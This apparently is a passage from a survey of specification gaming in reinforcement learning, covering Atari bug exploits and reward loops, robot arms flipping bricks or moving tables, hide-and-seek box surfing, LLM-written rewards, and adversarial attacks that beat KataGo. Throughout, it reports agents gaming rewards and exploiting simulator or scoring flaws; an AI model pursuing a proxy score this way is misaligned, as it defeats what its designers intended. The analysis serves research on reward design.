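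The jump in the best score came from a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, for a reason Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points before the time limit.

The agent triggered the bug in only 8 of the 30 evaluation games. Eight scores of about 970,000 are enough to give a mean of about 259,000 over 30 games, so the other 22 games contributed very little. The record-breaking agent therefore earned an ordinary score in a typical game. Its network always chose the action it rated highest, so a few idle moves at the start were enough to determine whether it triggered the bug.

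During training, each copy played only one game per update, so a copy that triggered the bug in that game would have ranked at the top even if it usually failed to do so. This may be why training could favour such an unreliable exploit.

The researchers also trained three networks on Q\*bert with a newer evolutionary algorithm from OpenAI, using the same computing budget. The best averaged 12,775 points, so only one of the six runs shows the bug in its final scores. More training made finding the bug possible but far from certain, even after 4,000 processor-hours.

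In the second exploit, which involves no programming error, the agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so the agent can repeat the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let training episodes continue across lives so that agents could learn strategies of this kind.

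Baiting the enemy is probably a suboptimal loop. Toromanoff and colleagues use a list that puts the Q\*bert world record at 2,400,000 points, and the bug earned far more points than any other Q\*bert run in the study. A stronger optimizer should therefore stop baiting the enemy but trigger the bug more reliably, although both exploits came from the same algorithm, game and reward.

In the study's other games, the agents mostly played poorly. In Seaquest, the agent dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In Enduro, it stayed in the middle of the road and kept bumping into other cars. Because the rewards were not clipped, agents concentrated on rare, valuable targets. The best Space Invaders agent hit the mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear so that it could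 kill them for points, but it could not tell when the invincibility had worn off.

### Loops, time caps and a counter that resets

Toromanoff and colleagues tested the widest range of games, 61 Atari titles. They trained Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements, and their own stronger version, Rainbow-IQN, for 200 million frames on each game. They ran each agent once on most games and five times on 14 of them.

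Besides the Bank Heist loop, they found very similar ones in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agents fell into these loops quickly and stayed in them for the rest of training. World records show how much more the same scores had to offer:

| Game | Random play | Usual human baseline | World record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 82,058 |
| Kangaroo | 54 | 3,035 | 1,424,600 |
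| Krull | 1,567 | 2,666 | 104,100 |
| Tutankham | 16 | 168 | 5,384 |

The list has no record for Elevator Action.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs past monkeys to rescue her joey. The agents earned easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second. Toromanoff and colleagues blame poor exploration, possibly made worse by reward clipping, which would make a large reward for changing levels count no more than a small one. The problem persisted after Rainbow, and according to *HackAtari* (2024), a set of modified Atari games, agents still learned to punch monkeys instead of saving the joey. *HackAtari* offers an alternative reward for progress towards the joey, which may well help a weak learner, but the world record suggests that the original score already favours moving on.

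Short planning horizons may also keep agents in these loops. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.99), or about 100 steps. Hessel and colleagues let one of their agents adjust its own discount factor during training, and in Bank Heist and Tutankham its horizon grew to almost 1,000 steps or more. They do not report whether the agent escaped the loops, so the longer horizons only suggest that looking further ahead was useful in those games.

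Time limits made it harder to see which agents were better. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, the published scores of the agents Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN were almost identical because all three survived until the 30-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues compared their own Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN agents with human world records. Neither agent beat any record with a five-minute limit, and each beat one with a 30-minute limit. With no limit, Rainbow beat three and Rainbow-IQN beat four. In Atlantis and Defender, Rainbow-IQN was still playing and scoring after 100 hours.

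Caps also led to mistakes in published results. The highest reported score for Atlantis was 2,311,815. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this score almost certainly wrong because earning that much in 30 minutes seems impossible.

Asterix has a different problem because its score counter has only six digits. When the score reaches a million, the counter returns to zero and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's scores climb to a million and then drop to seemingly random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points gets a reported score of 50,000, which is lower than the score of an agent that dies at 900,000. The researchers found the same kind of error in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommended ignoring any reward that looks like a reset.

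An agent trained on clipped rewards loses only 1 point when the counter resets, so it has almost no reason to avoid the reset. Schaul and colleagues note that for an agent trained on the real rewards, the best policy is to stop scoring just before a million. This incentive matters only for agents good enough to get that far. Schaul and colleagues also found that the huge negative rewards from these resets repeatedly disrupted training with Pop-Art, which adapts quickly to recent rewards, while a method that used statistics from the whole of training remained stable.

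Agents could not exploit some errors. In Battle Zone, the emulator regularly got stuck, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned any reward nor ended the game. A single case could ruin a whole training run if nobody noticed it.

### What stronger agents did with the same scores

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that poor exploration was holding agents back. It tests an algorithm called Go-Explore on Atari games. Earlier agents often lost track of promising places they had visited, or failed to get back to them because they kept taking random actions on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has seen, grouping together those whose screens look similar. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the emulator to that exact point, and explores from there with random actions. If it finds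 a new situation, or a better route to a known one, it updates the archive.

The result is a set of high-scoring action sequences that work only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. In a second stage, Go-Explore uses these sequences as demonstrations to train a neural network that can handle random variation. Ecoffet and colleagues did this for eleven games that had been especially hard for earlier agents. The table compares four of these games, with world records from the list that Toromanoff and colleagues use.

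| Game | Best earlier agent | Average human | Go-Explore | World record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 69 | 160 | 260 | 300 |
| Centipede | 10,166 | 12,017 | 1,422,628 | 1,301,709 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,219,200 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 | −3,272 |

The Bowling score of 260 shows that the agent stopped avoiding strikes and spares. A player who never gets either can score at most 90 points, nine in each of ten frames, and reaching 260 requires many strikes. Go-Explore improved exploration, but it also replaced clipping with a scale chosen for each game from the rewards found during exploration, so the score can't be attributed to better exploration alone.

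In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked rooms, a version of Go-Explore that was also told the agent's position, room, level and keys averaged 1,731,645 points, beating the human world record. Its score was then limited mainly by a cap of 400,000 frames per game. Without the cap, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. Both results work out to roughly three to four points per frame, so at this level the score mostly measures how long the game is allowed to last.

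It is less clear whether Go-Explore ended the five loops. Its exploration stage found sequences of actions that beat the average human score in all 55 games tested, including Bank Heist, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. But the human baseline in Bank Heist is less than 1% of the world record, so a long enough loop might beat it too. Ecoffet and colleagues also skipped the second stage for the 44 games they considered already solved, so those games have only recorded sequences and no newly trained policy. The scores are good evidence that better play was possible, but nobody reports seeing the agents leave the loops.

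DeepMind's Agent57, released at about the same time, also beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's tests were easier because the games were mostly deterministic. Their own tests used "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so memorised sequences fail.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play, to surpass human performance in Skiing. Schaul and colleagues did it in under 2 billion with a small change to a simpler agent. Neural networks normally begin by predicting returns close to zero, which is far off in a game where every step brings a large penalty. Starting with a more realistic prediction meant the agent didn't need hundreds of millions of frames to correct that error. The number of frames an agent needs can therefore depend more on its initial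 predictions than on the reward.

### Camping in NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is much harder than the Atari games. The player must descend through a randomly generated dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, an achievement called Ascension. Ascension is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would have nothing to learn from. Researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

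In a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there. Dharna and colleagues present this as an example of Goodhart's law, since the agents raised their scores without getting closer to Ascension, which is how a player wins the game.

The agents may also camp because they are too weak to survive deeper in the game. Going deeper earns points too, but an agent that dies soon after leaving the early levels is right to stay. If an agent that can survive in deeper levels scores more there, better agents should stop camping. But if new monsters keep arriving and the time limit is generous, camping could remain the best policy however skilled the agent becomes, as circling does in the longer boat race. Testing this would require agents that can survive in the deeper levels but could still choose to stay near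 the surface.

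## Simulated and real robots, 2016 to 2026

A robot has no score counter, so researchers have to write its reward themselves. They usually add up several weighted terms, such as distance to a target, forward speed, energy use and contact with the ground. A simple example is Pusher, a standard test in which a simulated arm pushes an object to a goal. Farama Foundation, the organisation that maintains the software, lists weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.1 for the three terms, so the reward at each step is

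r = −0.5 × (distance from fingertip to object) − 1 × (distance from object to goal) − 0.1 × (squared size of the action).

Only the second term measures the task. The first is a shaping reward that draws the arm towards the object, and the third discourages violent movements.

The best policy depends on the weights given to distance and movement. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. An arm that never moves loses 0.5 points per step for distance, or 50 in total. Another arm takes 50 steps to deliver the object, with an average distance penalty of 0.25 and a squared action size of 3, and then rests at the goal without penalty. With a movement weight of 0.1, it loses 50 × (0.25 + 0.1 × 3) = 27.5 points, so moving is better. If the designer raises the movement weight above 0.25, staying still becomes better, and more training will not get the object delivered.

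Simulated robots add another source of error, the physics engine, a program that approximates how bodies move and collide. Later simulators had errors much like the ones that Sims's twitching swimmers exploited. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computation by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues recount that evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. With these larger time steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision, and the force pushing them back out made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

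### The Lego brick that the arm turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The most detailed reward they tried paid for progress at every step:

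| Situation | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Brick stacked | 1 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears the other brick |
| Fingers around the brick, not yet lifted | 0.125 |
| Anything else | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers near the brick |

The rising parts use the function 1 − tanh²(wd), where d is a distance and w is a constant. It equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

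The flipped brick that Krakovna and colleagues describe appeared while Popov and colleagues were designing this reward, because they had calculated the grasping term from the wrong point on the brick, its bottom face. The published version instead requires the brick to reach a height that Popov and colleagues consider possible only if the arm is holding it.

Flipping the brick may have been a sub-optimal loop, although people usually cite it as an example of a reward with a bad maximum. The failure appeared under a reward that also rewarded stacking. If the other terms were as in the table, an arm that flipped the brick could earn at most 0.5 per step, or 75 points per episode, while agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. A better learner would then stop flipping. For an arm rewarded only for grasping, flipping would earn as many points as lifting and would be easier to learn.

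Popov and colleagues encountered two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 25 points in total. If placing it takes 10 steps without reward, a successful attempt earns 90 points and a failed one earns none. Attempting to stack then earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time. An arm that succeeds less often earns more by holding on, so it gets no practice at stacking.

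Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The published stacking term instead compares a single point near the centre of the upper brick with its target position, so it rejects an upside-down brick only if the tolerance is tight.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid shaping rewards. They started episodes at random points along the successful runs of an existing controller, so the arm often began close to a finished stack. The arm then learned within 1 million steps from a reward of 1 for stacking and 0 otherwise. With the detailed reward and the ordinary starting position, it had needed just under 10 million. Changing where episodes begin adds no new reward terms for the arm to exploit, but it requires a person or program that can already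 perform the task.

### The arm that moved the table

A simple reward for the final outcome can fail too. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released FetchPush, a task in which a robot arm with locked fingers has to push a box across a table to a target. At each step the reward is 0 if the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. In 2018 a user named Chopra filed a bug report about an arm that got the box to the target by moving the table. The report is cited in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases.

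Chopra had trained the arm with hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from failed attempts by treating the place where the box ended up as the target. This may have helped the arm discover the trick. If it bumped the table and the box moved 20 cm, the method would have counted the bump as a correct way to move a box 20 cm.

Plappert and colleagues trained their own agents on this task for 95,000 episodes, or 4.75 million steps, which is about 53 hours of robot time at 25 actions per second. They say the learned behaviour was usually a mixture of pushing and rolling, and do not mention the table moving. One bug report is weak evidence of how often the exploit appears or how much training it takes.

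The reward matched the stated task almost perfectly, but the designers had assumed that the table would not move. Fixing the table to the floor in the simulator would remove the exploit without changing the reward. Measuring the target's position relative to the table would also work, because the target would then move with the box. The current version documented by the Farama Foundation keeps the 5 cm rule and offers an alternative reward, the negative of the distance between the box and the target. This alternative would not prevent the exploit, because moving the table also shortens that distance.

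It is also doubtful whether this was a simulator bug. A light table on a smooth floor would slide in a real laboratory, so the trick might work there.

### Walking without feet

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to prepare a large collection of gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot could quickly try alternatives. MAP-Elites sorts gaits by the fraction of time each of the six feet touches the ground, and keeps the fastest gait for each combination.

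One combination required a six-legged robot to walk without any of its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the algorithm found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. The simulator did not count foot contact during the first few tenths of a second, so the robot had time to turn over.

Lehman and colleagues classify this gait as an unexpected but valid solution. Cully's team had no reason to fix anything, because they wanted as many ways of walking as possible and a robot with broken feet might need this one. A designer who used the same fitness function but wanted to protect the robot's back from scratches would call the gait reward hacking, and would have to penalise ground contact by any part of the body except the feet.

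In another experiment with MAP-Elites, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open, and they then closed around the box. Lehman and colleagues listed this case among software and hardware bugs, although, like the elbow gait, it got around a restriction by using a part of the robot that the researchers had not considered.

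### Hide-and-seek

The best record of when new strategies appeared during training comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents in an area containing walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Each game began with a preparation phase, in which the seekers could not move and no agent earned reward. At each step after that, the hiders received 1 point if they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

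At first the agents only ran away and chased each other. Then each team found strategies that forced the other to adapt:

| Strategy | Games played by then |
| --- | --- |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb over the walls with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | 380 million |

In the last strategy, a seeker used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then held on to the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. An agent gripping the box beneath it therefore dragged the box along. A real person standing on a box cannot do this, because their feet would push the box the other way. Baker told the news site Inverse that the team was "probably the most surprised"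 by box surfing.

The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers could move. In most cases in this section, a programmer had to notice and fix the exploit. Here, stopping the exploit increased the opposing team's reward, and the team could do so without any change to the code or the reward function.

Some exploits gave the opponents no chance to respond. In early versions, hiders occasionally took a box and ran endlessly away from the play area with it. This worked because the reward covered only staying out of sight and had no term for leaving the area. The researchers added a penalty of 10 points for leaving a square 18 metres across. Since staying hidden earns at most 1 point per step, leaving was no longer worthwhile.

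Two other exploits relied on errors in the contact physics. Hiders removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The points in training when these exploits and the endless running appeared have not been published, so only box surfing can be placed in the sequence. It appeared 270 million games after the hiders began locking the ramps, when the game might have looked settled, and a test that stopped at 200 million games would have missed it.

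The number of games does not fully measure the optimization pressure either. OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the neural networks. With the two smallest sizes, the agents did not learn to lock the ramps away within the number of games allowed. Above those sizes, larger batches greatly shortened training time but made little difference to the number of games needed.

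Reward curves would not have revealed the exploits. Whatever one team gains, the other loses, so the combined reward inside the play area is always zero, whether the agents are learning, stuck or exploiting the physics. OpenAI notes that reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game. Researchers had to watch the agents play or track what happened to the objects.

### What real hardware changes

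A policy that depends on a simulator bug usually fails on a real robot, because real physics has no free energy or missing collisions. The failure is easy to see, and researchers can then correct the simulator and train again. Many also randomly vary masses, friction and delays during simulated training to prepare the policy for differences between the simulation and the real machine. This makes it harder to exploit an error that needs exact conditions, such as a ramp at one particular angle. Random variation would probably not have stopped box surfing, since agents could push themselves along in every version of the game.

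A bad objective survives the move to hardware, because the behaviour that earned reward in simulation earns it in reality too. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes two cases in which robots learned on real machines:

- A hobbyist rewarded a Roomba vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back. The source is a social media post.
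- A Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or go forward earned reward for staying on a track. It avoided a difficult curve by reversing along a straight section, which it managed by alternating left and right turns.

Neither robot exploited an error in physics. The Roomba's designer could add rear sensors or penalise reversing. The line follower needed a reward for progress along the track.

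Hardware also has peculiarities that an optimizer can exploit. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a reconfigurable chip, selecting those that could best tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did so perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip, and performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Moving the design to a second chip would have exposed the problem, just as moving from simulation to a robot exposes a physics bug. The change of conditions between training and use reveals such problems, so a policy trained and used on the same robot is less protected from them.

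Krakovna and colleagues add that simulator bugs are a kind of wrong assumption, and that designers also make wrong assumptions about the real world. Their example is a traffic management system that finds a security hole in the software that routes the cars.

Training entirely on real robots avoids simulator bugs. In 2017, Popov and colleagues estimated that their stacking task would take less than 10 hours on 16 robots. *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) later trained robots to stack objects of various shapes from camera images, using only data collected by real robots. The method needed no simulator or human demonstrations because it kept reusing old data, including data from poor attempts. It clearly beat the best earlier results on a standard test.

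Real robots are also slow, which limits how hard anyone can optimize a reward on them. If a game of hide-and-seek took ten seconds, a single set of robots would need about 120 years to play 380 million games. Some rewards that seem safe on hardware may never have been tested with an optimizer as strong as those used in simulation.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also asked language models to write robot rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. The system then repeated these steps five times:

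1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. A reinforcement learner trains a robot with each of them.
3. A measure of success written by people, such as forward speed, scores each trained robot.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with figures on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes improved versions.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 environments, with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

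This procedure catches many of the mistakes described above. A reward that taught an arm to flip a brick would score badly on a measure of finished stacks, and Eureka would discard it. But the search, which can involve 80 training runs, also optimizes for the human-written measure. If that measure is wrong, Eureka selects the rewards that exploit it best. A physics bug that makes a robot faster would also raise the score, because the measure is calculated in the same simulator.

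Ma and colleagues' results show a mild form of this problem. They used Eureka to train a simulated humanoid to run, then let people steer the search with written comments on how the robot moved. The robot trained with comments was slower, but 15 of 20 people preferred the way it ran. Speed was an imperfect proxy for good running, so the search based on speed alone sacrificed some of what people wanted.

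Later work has moved towards simpler rewards. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), Li, Zuo and colleagues took models that had learned to control simulated robots by imitating demonstrations and trained them further with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. With one demonstration per task, the further training raised the success rate on a set of long tasks from 17.1% to 91.7%. It also produced a shortcut that the researchers named "pushcut". In one task, the demonstrations showed a robot picking up a can and setting it down beside a pot, but the trained robot pushed the can there.

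The researchers welcomed pushing as a new skill, much as Cully's team accepted the elbow gait. Pushing works well for a closed can. If the can were open and full, a reward that checked only its final position would still give 1 point to a robot that spilled the contents on the way.

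## Board games and strategy games, 2016 to 2026

Programs for Go and chess usually train on a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. Training on this reward has made programs far stronger than any human player, and further training kept making them better at winning.

### Winning as the whole objective

The win-or-lose reward measures the objective directly rather than by proxy. Designers want a Go program to win, and the rules of Go define a win exactly, so the reward code applies the same test as the people watching the match. Even a very strong optimizer therefore finds hardly any cases in which the reward and the objective differ.

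The rules also leave little room for bugs. Handling stone placement, captures, repeated positions and the final count in Go takes far less code than a physics engine. In self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, an unsound trick earns reward only until the opposing copy learns to counter it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, showed that good play can look odd. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn to play that move only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, recalls that Go players suspected the operator of a mistake. Such a strange move from an agent with a hand-written reward would be a reason to look for an exploit, but AlphaGo's objective was to win the game, and the move helped it do so. A later version, AlphaGo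 Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that humans had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own, which human players now study.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for how much training this kind of reward has withstood. KataGo, an open-source Go program, needed 513 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) of training to beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo's later networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much, and were stronger.

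The reward is exact only if the result depends solely on legal moves. The tic-tac-toe player evolved in 1997 was also rewarded for winning, and it won by crashing its opponents' programs.

### Slack moves and slow wins

A win-or-lose reward does not specify how a program should win. During AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators noticed moves that seemed bad because they gave up points. Irpan (2016) explained that a game program maximizes its chance of victory. Similarly, according to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a half-point win was as good for AlphaGo as any other win.

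Suppose one move has a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another has a 97% chance of winning by 20.5 points. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move has an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the program gives up 20 points for a slightly safer win. If both moves are certain to win, each has an expected reward of exactly 1. The program then chooses between them based on small errors in its estimates, and it may give up points without making the win any safer. A spectator can't easily tell whether a move that gives up points made the win safer.

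Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, became known for delaying the finish in won positions. In the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one user points out that a win counts the same however late it comes. If a win in 100 moves earned 1 point, a win in 90 moves 1.1 and a win in 80 moves 1.2, Leela would learn to checkmate sooner.

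That bonus would also change which moves are best. A certain win in 100 moves scores 1 point. An attack that wins in 80 moves with probability p, and otherwise loses for 0 points, scores 1.2p on average, so it is the better choice whenever p exceeds 83%. A program that maximized its average score would therefore lose up to one in six of the games it could have won with certainty.

A program can avoid this by using speed only to break ties. Leela's developers added an output called the moves left head. According to Haque (2021), it predicts how many single moves remain in the game. With that estimate, a program can pick the quicker of two wins while winning remains the goal.

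KataGo's developer, David Wu, did change the reward. He wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, where a player who ignores the margin gives poor advice. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the total as

u(x) = sign(x) + c·f((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final score difference, b is the width of the board and f is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score it currently expects. Since f is steepest around x₀, a few extra points are worth having even in a game that is already won, while a large but unlikely gain adds little.

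With c at 0.4, the score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Every win is therefore worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so a certain win is always better than a certain loss, whatever the margin. When the result is uncertain, KataGo can give up some chance of winning for a better score. Each percentage point of winning probability adds 0.02 to the expected reward, so a move that raises the average score term by 0.05 outweighs a 2-point drop in the chance of winning. This makes the reward a slightly imperfect proxy for winning, but KataGo still became the strongest Go program available to the public.

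### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. The researchers measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

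This attack depends on the scoring rules. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, which would leave KataGo far ahead. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional features for human scoring, and KataGo had trained on the computer rules used here at least as often as on any other set. It therefore lost by a definition of winning that it had trained on, so passing was a mistake, even though the same pass would often be sensible between people.

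The researchers then blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that is not allowed to pass has to move. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

Training against the patched KataGo produced a second, more serious attack, which does not depend on how the game is scored. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Human amateurs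 beat the adversary easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

The cyclic attack exposes a weakness in KataGo's policy, not its reward. KataGo correctly scores −1 when it loses these games, so an agent that maximized this reward more fully would learn to protect its rings of stones. The effect of more search supports this. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, although ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

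KataGo trains against itself, so beating a copy of itself serves as a proxy for beating anyone. But in theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If so, the proxy is sound at its maximum, and KataGo's training has not come close enough to that maximum.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This soon stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and built a defence of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

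| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on chosen positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on chosen positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on chosen positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
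| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The separately trained attack in the last row used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. But it does poorly against deeper search, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

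A third defence used a vision transformer instead of the type of neural network shared by KataGo and all the other Go programs known to be vulnerable. The site's *Vision transformer* page reports that the new program was just short of superhuman and still lost to the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would correct how it evaluates rings of stones.

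### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather minerals and gas, construct buildings, raise an army and try to destroy everything the opponent has built. DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released a version for AI research in 2017. It had two rewards (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, *StarCraft II*, 2017). One was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other was the change in the Blizzard score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, completed research, and living units and buildings.

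Researchers trained three kinds of neural network on each reward against the game's easiest built-in opponent, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. Each run lasted 600 million steps, which is more than six years of play. None of the agents learned to win a game.

Most agents trained on the Blizzard score built nothing and let their starting workers carry on mining. This was sub-optimal even for raising the score, because more workers would have mined more. In a separate exercise that rewarded only collecting minerals and gas, the best agent averaged 3,978, compared with 7,566 for a top-ranked human player.

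Better learning might get the agents to mine more, but not to attack. The Blizzard score gives no points for destroying enemy buildings, and winning ends the game, which stops the player's income. Suppose a base brings in 1,000 points a minute. A player who wins after 10 minutes finishes with 10,000 points, while one who defends the base until a 30-minute time limit gets 30,000. A strong agent would build a large economy and leave the enemy's last building standing. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found a mild version of this problem in a somewhat better agent, whose score and win rate did not always rise together. The agent could miss the best moment to attack while it was raising its score.

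The most successful agent trained on wins, ties and losses avoided losing by moving its buildings out of the enemy's reach until the game ended in a tie. It could do this because it played the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can take off. This was sensible play for an agent that never won. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that fights and wins with probability p averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than a tie only if p is above 50%. An agent that usually wins would therefore lose reward by flying away. A designer who thinks a tie is no better than a loss could score both −1, although a weak agent would then have even less to learn from.

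The 2018 study shows that an exact reward can make learning harder. Training on wins and losses worked about as well as a hand-written reward against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against a strong one.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 pits two teams of five heroes against each other, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base called the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning arrives very late. OpenAI therefore trained its program, OpenAI Five, mainly on shaping rewards for things that human players consider good. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list all of them, including these:

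| Event | Reward | Paid to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Enemy barracks destroyed | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Enemy tower destroyed | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Hero dies | −1 | That hero |
| Hero kills an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |

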